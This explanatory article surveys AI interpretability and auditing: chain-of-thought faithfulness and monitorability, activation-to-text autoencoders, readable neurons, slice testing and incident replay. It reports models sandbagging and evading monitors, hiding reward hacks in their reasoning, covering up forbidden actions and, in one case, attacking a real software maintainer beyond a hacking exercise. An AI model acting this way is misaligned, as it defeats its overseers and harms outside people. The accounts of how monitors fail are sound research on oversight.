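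Later work confirms that models can detect injections, but raises doubts about how much they can report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates with no false positives across many prompts. The ability came mainly from post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Models may be capable of more than they usually show, since removing the internal directions linked to refusing requests improved detection by about 50%, and adding a trained pattern improved it by about 75%.

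Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open-source models. These models could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably identify the injected concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Detecting a disturbance is less useful than identifying it for anyone who wants to know what drove an output. An applicant's nationality is an ordinary part of the input, unlike an injected pattern, so a model that detects disturbances might report nothing. Researchers have also tried translating internal values directly into text, which doesn't depend on what the model reports about itself.

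### When the model needs the written steps

Written reasoning should be more informative when the model cannot reach the answer without it. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. The models could often still reach the right answer, which suggests that much of the text did not affect it. How much the reasoning mattered varied with the model and the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also inserted errors and measured their effect on what the model wrote next. It concludes that task difficulty influences whether reasoning has a causal role.

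*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while the network processes the text. It can return to the first layer only through a token that the model has written.

Suppose a network has 100 layers, each layer can carry out one step of a calculation, and a task needs 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before. A single pass covers at most 100 steps, so the model needs at least ten passes and must write an intermediate result into its text for the next pass at least nine times.

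This argument shows that some information must pass through the text, but not that a person could read it there, since the model might use an unusual code. The argument also does not apply to short calculations. An applicant's nationality could change a loan decision in far fewer than 100 steps, and most of the shortcuts that X-ray classifiers use could also work within that limit. Written reasoning is therefore more likely to reveal a long plan than a simple bias.

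The hint test results fit this. Following a professor's suggestion takes almost no reasoning, however hard the question is, and Chen and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on the harder of their two question sets. In a 2025 post, *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*, the evaluation group METR used hints too complicated to exploit without working through them. The reasoning then nearly always showed that the model had used the hint.

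Some new designs would allow longer unwritten calculations, for example by running the same layers several times before each token. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a measure of how many steps in a row a model can carry out without writing anything down. Redwood also wants AI companies to publish how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow. Developers choose the architecture, so they can supply this information even if they don't know what a particular answer depended on.

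### Monitoring, and the decline in GPT-6 Astra

Companies mostly read written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. A common target is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training through a shortcut the developer did not intend, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. OpenAI researchers found plans to do this written openly in the reasoning of one of their models. *CoT Monitoring* reports that a second language model, GPT-4o, was very effective at spotting them. In this case, written reasoning exposed a learned dependence, although the monitor was used to detect one broad type of behaviour.

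Monitorability means how well a reader of the reasoning can predict properties of the model's behaviour. It differs from faithfulness, because reasoning can be accurate in everything it mentions and still omit the one fact a monitor needs. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose three ways of measuring it:

- **Intervention:** the researchers change something in the task, as in the hint test, and check whether the reasoning reveals its effect.
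- **Process:** they use tasks that allow only a few routes to the answer and check whether the reasoning shows which one the model took.
- **Outcome-property:** they check whether a reader can tell from the reasoning that the output has a certain property, such as being a reward hack.

In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, Guan and colleagues use 13 evaluations covering 24 task environments and report that monitorability rose as models reasoned at greater length. They also warn that it may be fragile under different training procedures or further scaling.

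OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports that warning. It reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

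OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the decline in monitorability to the model's greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. Shorter reasoning is probably not the whole explanation, because the system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes lower monitorability than Sol's "across most output token lengths".

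*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives independent evidence of how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. When models had to answer in a single token, Astra reached at least 98% accuracy on 10 benchmarks, while the earlier GPT-5.5 reached the ceiling on 4. The test suite no longer contained enough hard tasks to show where Astra fails, so to estimate how long a task it could manage, the analysts added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed a score of zero on them. The estimate is therefore rough, but the benchmark scores don't depend on that assumption.

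OpenAI argues for continued monitoring because Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, and because most of the worrying results come from tests in which it was instructed to evade monitors. The company also reports that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the monitor relied partly on written reasoning, lower monitorability would also reduce the number of flags. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the company's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

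A developer can also release a model without knowing how well the model controls its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on a benchmark of this ability. The benchmark did not exist when Google released the model, so its release documents could not have included the score.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Google has published evidence that training can remove information about a behaviour from a model's written reasoning without removing the behaviour itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. Cheng quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

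Over the course of training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. At the start, 11.2% of the hacks went unmentioned. At the end, 36.4% did. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
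| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled, and hacking overall rose by a quarter. Counting only suspicious words would have suggested that hacking had fallen by more than half.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process that had penalised it. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Its direction is less surprising, because *CoT Monitoring* had already described a deliberate experiment in which a model under this kind of pressure learned to hide its intentions and continued to hack. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise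 what its models write in their reasoning.

A developer who reports that a model's reasoning rarely mentions shortcuts should therefore also report whether training put pressure on that reasoning. The developer usually knows this or can check its training records, but outsiders cannot tell from the reasoning alone.

### Testing the reasons a model gives

Anthropic uses a model's written reasoning as one piece of evidence among several when it investigates misbehaviour. Its researchers read this reasoning with caution and check how the behaviour changes in similar runs or when they remove part of the situation.

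*Position* describes a more systematic version, which starts from the factors given as decisive in the model's reasoning. Suppose a model refuses 100 loan applications and cites high debts in every case. The lender lowers the debts in each application, changes nothing else and runs the model again. If 90 refusals become approvals, debts did matter in those cases. If only 20 do, most of the explanations cited a factor that was not decisive by itself.

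Unlike the hint test, this procedure doesn't require the developer to think of the factor beforehand, because the candidates come from the model's text. The procedure can confirm or refute a stated reason, but it can't find one that the reasoning never mentions. For example, the 90 approvals don't rule out a bias in which the model tolerates higher debts from applicants of another nationality.

*Position* also proposes using such checks in training, so that models learn to give reasons that match their behaviour. The penalty in Google's run discouraged the model from mentioning a shortcut, whereas a consistency check would penalise it for giving a reason that has no effect. But a model could still score well by accurately describing the factors that the training checks vary and omitting the rest. Developers would therefore need to test the method on factors that they had kept out of training.

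## Looking for the causes inside the network

A model's explanation of its answer can omit the factor that decided the answer, but that factor still has to act through the network. If an applicant's nationality changes a loan recommendation, it does so by changing activations, the numbers that the network calculates between reading the application and writing the reply. A large language model produces thousands of activations for every token at every layer. A developer can record them all, but it is much harder to work out what they represent and which of them affected the output.

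### Features and the paths between them

Researchers often got confusing results when they took the obvious approach of examining one neuron at a time to see what made it respond. One well-known neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a direction across several neurons. For example, two neurons can store three concepts along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value then depends on all three concepts, so that value alone doesn't identify any of them.

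A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such directions. It rewrites an activation list h as a sum:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

The d's are directions learned from many recorded activations, and each a gives the strength of one direction. Training favours an accurate sum in which most of the a's are zero. In the two-neuron example, the activation (−0.5, 0.87) needs only the second direction. Researchers call each direction a feature and label it by reading the texts on which it is strongest. A concept that was rare in the recorded activations may get no direction, and a label can be wrong.

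An attribution graph connects the features that were active for one output. Software uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the word the model produced. This is feature attribution applied to internal values instead of pixels, so researchers still have to check the estimates by changing a feature and seeing whether the output changes.

### How one sentence halved a test score

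Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used such features to explain a dependence they could already measure from the model's answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option multiple-choice questions. When they added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

With two options, guessing would give about 50%. The score therefore can't show whether the model had lost track of the right answer or had identified it and then chosen the other one. The researchers looked at the model's attention heads, the parts that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each earlier token, a head multiplies a list of numbers from the current token (the query, q) by a list from the earlier one (the key, k):

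attention score = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + qₙkₙ

The head then converts the scores into shares of attention. In an invented example with two tokens, scores of 3 for the right token and 1 for the wrong one give shares of 88% and 12%. Subtracting 2.5 from the right token's score changes the shares to 38% and 62%.

Goel and colleagues found an effect of this kind. Features for detected harm on the key side combined with features for refusal on the query side to lower the correct answer's score, so the relevant heads no longer attended to it. A single refusal feature was responsible on the query side. Turning it down brought accuracy back to 93% and recovered 58 of the 67 right answers the model had lost because of the harmful sentences.

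That is much better evidence than a plausible label on a feature, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed with it. They still ask readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting. The researchers also knew which input factor to study, because they had written the harmful sentences themselves. Developers often have only a strange output and don't know which input factor to test.

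### Translating activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that doesn't require researchers to suspect a particular cause beforehand. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation list in place of a token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation list from that description alone.

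Training reduces the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the original and the reproduced list:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the verbaliser's text and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to recover h from that text. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient steps. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

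The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

share = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The average activation is h̄. A share of 0 means a system does no better than reproducing h̄ every time, and a share of 1 means it is perfect. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstruction therefore omits 20% to 40% of the variation, and the missing part may matter. If an applicant's nationality accounted for 1% of the variation in the activations, a description could omit it and still score 0.99. The average loss in ordinary training hides failures on small groups of images for the same reason.

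This loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text turned into gibberish while the share of variance explained went up. The researchers now first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be tracking at a given point in a text. After this step alone, the share of variance explained is 0.3 to 0.4, though the researchers acknowledge that the step introduces unknown biases.

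To check for a hidden code in the finished descriptions, they paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Testing a description by editing it

A readable description could still be unrelated to what the model does next. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the descriptions mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model began the second line.

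The researchers edited the description at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two results, Δ. They then added this difference to the model's real activation at the line break:

new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push. When α was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

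One possible reason is that the plan has most of its effect at a different layer from the one the autoencoder reads, or that it is spread over several tokens. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction changed nothing in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. A failed intervention may mean only that the researchers intervened in the wrong place.

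Another weakness of the rhyme test is that the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the push may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model as before. Odd answers became much more common, and random pushes had less effect. Because the edit didn't mention the answer, this is better evidence that the description had captured something that influenced the choice. But the behaviour varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

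### From replies in Russian to faulty training data

The method was more useful on a problem that nobody had created deliberately. Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One prompt that led to a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but that word did not seem to be the cause. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

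According to the descriptions, the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted the languages named in the descriptions for five conversations, which had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each conversation, the language of the eventual reply appeared in the descriptions well before the model used it. Other foreign languages were hardly mentioned, so the verbaliser was not naming languages at random.

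The model had settled on a native language for the user with very little evidence in the prompt. The researchers suspected that it had learned to do this in training. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, a model could lower its loss on those examples by detecting faint traces of the user's language. They later found such pairs in the training data.

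The changed drink, the language counts and the faulty pairs each support a separate step of this case. The most direct test of the last step would be to retrain the model without the pairs and see whether the switching stopped. Even so, this is a rare example of researchers tracing an unexplained output back through the network to the data behind it. Anthropic had the faulty pairs all along without noticing them, just as Zech and colleagues at first overlooked the colour-inverted X-rays. An outsider who noticed the Russian replies could not have searched the training data.

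### Invented details

The descriptions also contain false statements. For the couplet about the carrot, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were accurate more often than names and quotations, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens.

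Deleting individual true statements from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting individual false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any particular statement was true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat over training, so longer training may not solve the problem.

A reader can check the verbaliser's claims about the prompt by reading the prompt, but has no similar way to check its claims about the model's reasoning, which are usually what a developer cares about. Because the verbaliser is a capable language model, it may infer things that the network never did. Suppose an activation from a loan application reflects the name of a foreign city, and the description mentions the applicant's nationality. The network may not have inferred a nationality, and even if it did, its recommendation may not have depended on it. To find out, the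 lender would still have to change the city and run the model again.

For this reason the researchers use the descriptions to form hypotheses and other methods to test them. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this: a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem and outweighed the feature for the tool's 92.

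Some internal states have no independent check of this kind. One is evaluation awareness, in which a model treats its situation as a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of it on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users who had allowed the company to train on their data. Testers flagged a conversation if the description of any of 50 sampled tokens showed such signs. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of only 0.5% per description would flag about 22% of conversations. The low figure for ordinary conversations makes false alarms unlikely as a general explanation, but they could be more common on benchmark problems, which are a different kind of text.

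Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, and the measured awareness fell or stayed the same in each. They conclude that the measure is suitable for comparing tests, but that 26% should not be read as the model's degree of belief. If a model behaves differently when it treats a task as a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in use.

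The amount of computation required also limits the method. At about 500 tokens per description, describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating 5 million tokens. The researchers consider longer transcripts impractical to read in full, so they have to choose which parts to examine. In an experiment with a deliberately misaligned model, the descriptions helped auditors find a hidden objective, but a company could not use this method to check everything its models write.

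### Two laboratories change their priorities

Researchers who study the internals of networks long had the more ambitious aim of taking a network apart into understandable components and explaining how those components produce its behaviour. Two of the leading groups have moved away from that aim.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe their team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI turns out well. The team had earlier published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. It now chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage and measures progress by experiment.

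In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of the cases that had influenced him. He still expects research on internals to help with safety, but he wants researchers to prove its value on proxy tasks, which are measurable, stand in for the real problem, and can be run on today's models.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and other needs had become urgent. Models have become harder to monitor from their written reasoning, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Claude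 and other AI models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents need to know what in the situation led to the action, and the written record may not show it.

Lindsey expects tools that translate activations into text to help with both problems. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on them, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team also continues basic research on how models work and how training generalises.

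Both laboratories now judge explanations largely by what people can do with them. Lee, Liu and colleagues made a related argument in May 2026, that rigorous interpretation is a form of evaluation. An evaluation is useful because its result could have been different and because it reveals something about how a system will behave. By that standard, an explanation should predict something its authors did not already know. The account of the harmful sentences does well, since it implied that turning down one feature would restore the right answers, and it mostly did. It would do better still if it could predict which new questions the model will get wrong.

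This standard is stricter than the comparison with untrained networks recommended in the dead-salmon critique, because an explanation can pass that comparison and still be useless to a developer. Its drawback is that researchers can test only for problems they have thought of, so a method that does well on a proxy task may miss a dependence that nobody included in the task. The researchers found the faulty translation pairs because they read the descriptions without a specific question in mind.

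### The claim that neurons are readable after all

While the large laboratories were lowering their ambitions, a researcher at the startup Goodfire argued that the original aim might be achievable. News reports in the autumn of 2026 presented this as an easier way to see inside the black box. *AI's black box may not be so black after all* (Van Rooyen, 6 November 2026) reported that the claim had drawn wide attention and that South African experts regarded the findings as unverified. The claim appears to come from an informal essay by Nick Cammarata. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November with the technical evidence.

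In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the evidence for superposition. The neuron that responded to both cats and cars had helped persuade researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. When he retrained the same image network with later improvements to its architecture, almost every neuron in its last layer became easy to interpret, whereas almost none had been before. Neurons in smaller versions did not mix unrelated things either, but covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car.

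Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model to be interpretable. The figures are hard to compare because the models and tools differ and because, as he acknowledges, the share depends on what counts as one job and how many weak responses the analyst includes. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as one concept growing, but a stricter judge might count several.

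Tigges and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the idea. They conclude that neurons are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that researchers can predict when they will respond. They tested their descriptions in several ways, such as by using them to predict a neuron's activity, and compared neurons with random directions in the network.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, provide independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it respond. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John" to the answer, for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the cases they sampled,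 a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, though these generally represented related concepts.

The sceptics quoted in *Media Monitor* object mainly to the larger conclusion. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. Cammarata himself says that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

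The main difficulty in finding which inputs drove an output is that neurons act in combination. Even if every neuron had a label, a loan recommendation could depend on thousands of them acting together. Some poles also remain unexplained. A network with a million neurons has two million poles, so the unexplained 2% to 4% comes to 40,000 to 80,000, and a rare shortcut could easily be among them.

Readable neurons would still have practical advantages because they need neither a second network nor labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

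They also helped explain what happens when developers try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested lowered the model's test score but appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who looked only at the score might wrongly document the knowledge as gone.

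## Finding the conditions under which a system fails

Heatmaps and labelled neurons help explain why a network produced an output. A hospital mostly needs to know when the output will be wrong, and a developer can investigate that without looking inside the network. The standard method is slice testing. The developer lists conditions that might matter, such as scanner type or patient age, collects test inputs for each one, and measures performance on each slice separately. This works only if every slice has enough inputs and the list includes the conditions that affect performance. Identifying those conditions is usually harder than collecting enough inputs.

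### How much a clean test shows

Suppose a system makes no mistakes on n test inputs from one slice. If its true failure rate there is p and the tests are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes 30 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. After 300 such tests, it could still be as high as 1%. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 inputs takes 30,000 tests without a failure. Similar inputs provide less evidence, so 300 films of 30 patients are not 300 independent tests. These limits also apply only to inputs that arise in the same way as the test inputs did.

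Conditions can matter in combination too. A network might cope with portable scanners and with children, but not with portable X-rays of children. With 20 yes/no conditions there are 190 pairs, and each pair has four combinations, which makes 760 in all. In a balanced test, the four combinations of every pair occur equally often. Such a test needs only 1,200 inputs to put 300 in each combination, because every input counts towards all 190 pairs. If all 1,200 tests are clean, the failure rate in any one pairwise combination is below about 1%, averaged over the other 18 conditions. (The 95% confidence applies to each combination separately. A bound that covers all 760 at once is about 3.2%.)

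Twenty conditions, each present or absent, can be combined in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways, and testing every combination with 300 inputs would take about 315 million inputs. A test with 1,200 inputs covers at most about 0.1% of the combinations. Its chance of finding a failure depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause that failure. If the developer sets each condition at random, with equal probability of being present or absent, a failure that always occurs when three particular conditions coincide should appear for about 150 of the 1,200 inputs. For a failure that needs ten conditions, the expected number is 1.2, and there is a 31% chance that it never appears.

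These tests cover only the listed conditions. Zech and colleagues had no reason to list inverted colours until they happened to notice them in the emergency films. An unlisted condition gets tested only by chance, and not at all if it never varies in the test data, however large the sample.

### Slices that nobody listed

Automatic slice discovery tries to find slices, or subsets of inputs, on which a system fails, without a predefined list of slices to check. A typical program runs the network on held-out inputs with known answers, records the network's activations for each input, and groups inputs whose activations are similar. A group with an unusually high error rate is a candidate blind spot.

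Some groups will show high error rates by chance. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of inputs everywhere, and the program divides 2,000 test inputs into 50 groups of 40. There is then about an even chance that at least one group shows an error rate of 15% or more. A developer should therefore check any suspicious group on new inputs. The method also needs the correct answer for each test input, and it cannot find a group that is missing from the data.

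A genuine group may still be hard to interpret. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) note that an earlier method by Sohoni and colleagues labels its groups only with numbers, so somebody has to work out what the inputs in each group have in common. Delzer and Bender had similar trouble with groups of heatmaps.

UNMASK, a program that looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, avoids this by starting from patterns that people can read. Ravuru and Srivastava tried it on MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The program works in stages:

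1. A language model reads 5,000 training examples in batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that is true or false for any sentence pair, such as "the second sentence contains a negation word". This produced 625 candidates.
2. The program repairs faulty code and merges patterns that are nearly the same, which left 172.
3. It tests whether each pattern goes with a particular label, first on one set of examples and then on another. From the patterns that passed both times, it selected the 10 strongest.
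4. It looks at examples where the pattern points to the wrong label and checks whether the classifier still favours that label. All 10 passed.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. Code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The program then measures how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

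The last stage, a counterfactual test, confirmed 9 of the 10 patterns for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa, a later model of similar design. The table shows five of these patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern, so a ratio of 1 means no association.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change in probability after removal | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
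| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 points | BERT only |
| "Always" or "every" first, "never" or "no" second | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

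The pattern with the strongest association in the data was the only one that failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this pattern is a poor example. Only 27 rewritten pairs were available for it, and the researchers calculated that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they saw. The average change was also almost as large as the one for negation words. It is safer to conclude that the test did not confirm that the models use this pattern than that they do not use it.

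As a check, the researchers ran the program on two collections of film reviews. The patterns it found were words such as "superb" and "terrible". Removing these words changed the classifier's probabilities by less than one percentage point on average. The program confirmed none of them, so it does not confirm a pattern merely because it correlates with the label.

UNMASK tests whether a model uses a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the model should use it. On a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, UNMASK confirmed 10 patterns. Six contained words for religious, ethnic or other groups and are plausible shortcuts. The pattern with the largest effect was the presence of insults such as "idiot", which a toxicity classifier has good reason to use.

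The code for each pattern can also supply group labels, which are usually needed by methods that improve accuracy on the group where a model does worst. Retraining BERT's last layer on data balanced across these groups raised worst-group accuracy on the comments from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above an earlier result of 70.1% with human-assigned labels.

The main limit is that every pattern must fit into a line of code, so the search would miss a shortcut based on topic or writing style. On one part of a benchmark for reward models, which score the replies of other models, none of 95 candidate patterns survived. The researchers could not tell whether the data contained no shortcuts or only ones that a line of code cannot express.

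### Images that differ in one feature

Pixels are harder than words to describe in code, so image researchers often have a second network produce the test cases. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, describe one such system, DETECT, which they released in January. It uses a StyleGAN, a network that creates realistic images from lists of numbers. Many of these numbers each control one recognisable property, such as pose, lighting or eyebrow shape.

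DETECT creates an image and uses gradients or similar methods to find the numbers that most affect the classifier under test. It changes one of them, creates the image again, and compares the classifier's outputs. A model that understands both images and text then judges whether the altered property matters to the task. If it does not, and the output for the target class F still moves by more than a chosen threshold τ, DETECT reports a spurious feature:

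|F(altered image) − F(original image)| > τ

In one example, changes to the eyebrows or the sunlight lowered the confidence of a classifier that detects glasses, and some made it give the wrong answer. When the altered property is relevant to the task, DETECT keeps adjusting it until the classifier changes its answer. The resulting images show where the classifier switches between "glasses" and "no glasses", and whether that point is sensible.

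The paper reports that DETECT found dependences that accuracy scores had not revealed, and that it found more of these failures than a leading method for locating spurious features. The shortcuts varied by model. Convolutional networks fully retrained for the task tended to rely on local details that occur together with the target, while transformers trained with weaker supervision relied more on global properties of the scene.

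Here the developer does not need to name the eyebrows in advance, which is an advantage over slice testing. But the numbers DETECT uses score 0.75 on a scale where 1 is complete separation of properties, so a change meant for the glasses may also alter the eyebrows. The StyleGAN can also vary only what varied in its training images. One trained on films from two hospitals could add or remove a metal token but could not produce the look of a scanner that neither hospital owned.

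### Replaying an incident

Sometimes investigators observe a failure first and have to work backwards to its cause. One method is to replay the events with something changed and see whether the failure happens again.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network with internet access. The model went beyond the exercise and targeted a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it targeted as simulated, so a simple explanation is that it would have stopped if it had known they were real.

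Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A model on a long task regularly replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary, because it can take in only a limited amount of text. The researchers took the summary from just before the key step and added statements that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access responded to its commands, so its actions affected nothing outside the experiment. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

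With about four statements added, most of the model's answers described the attack as harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 added, the model still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An explicit instruction therefore had a large effect, though with so few runs the true attack rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

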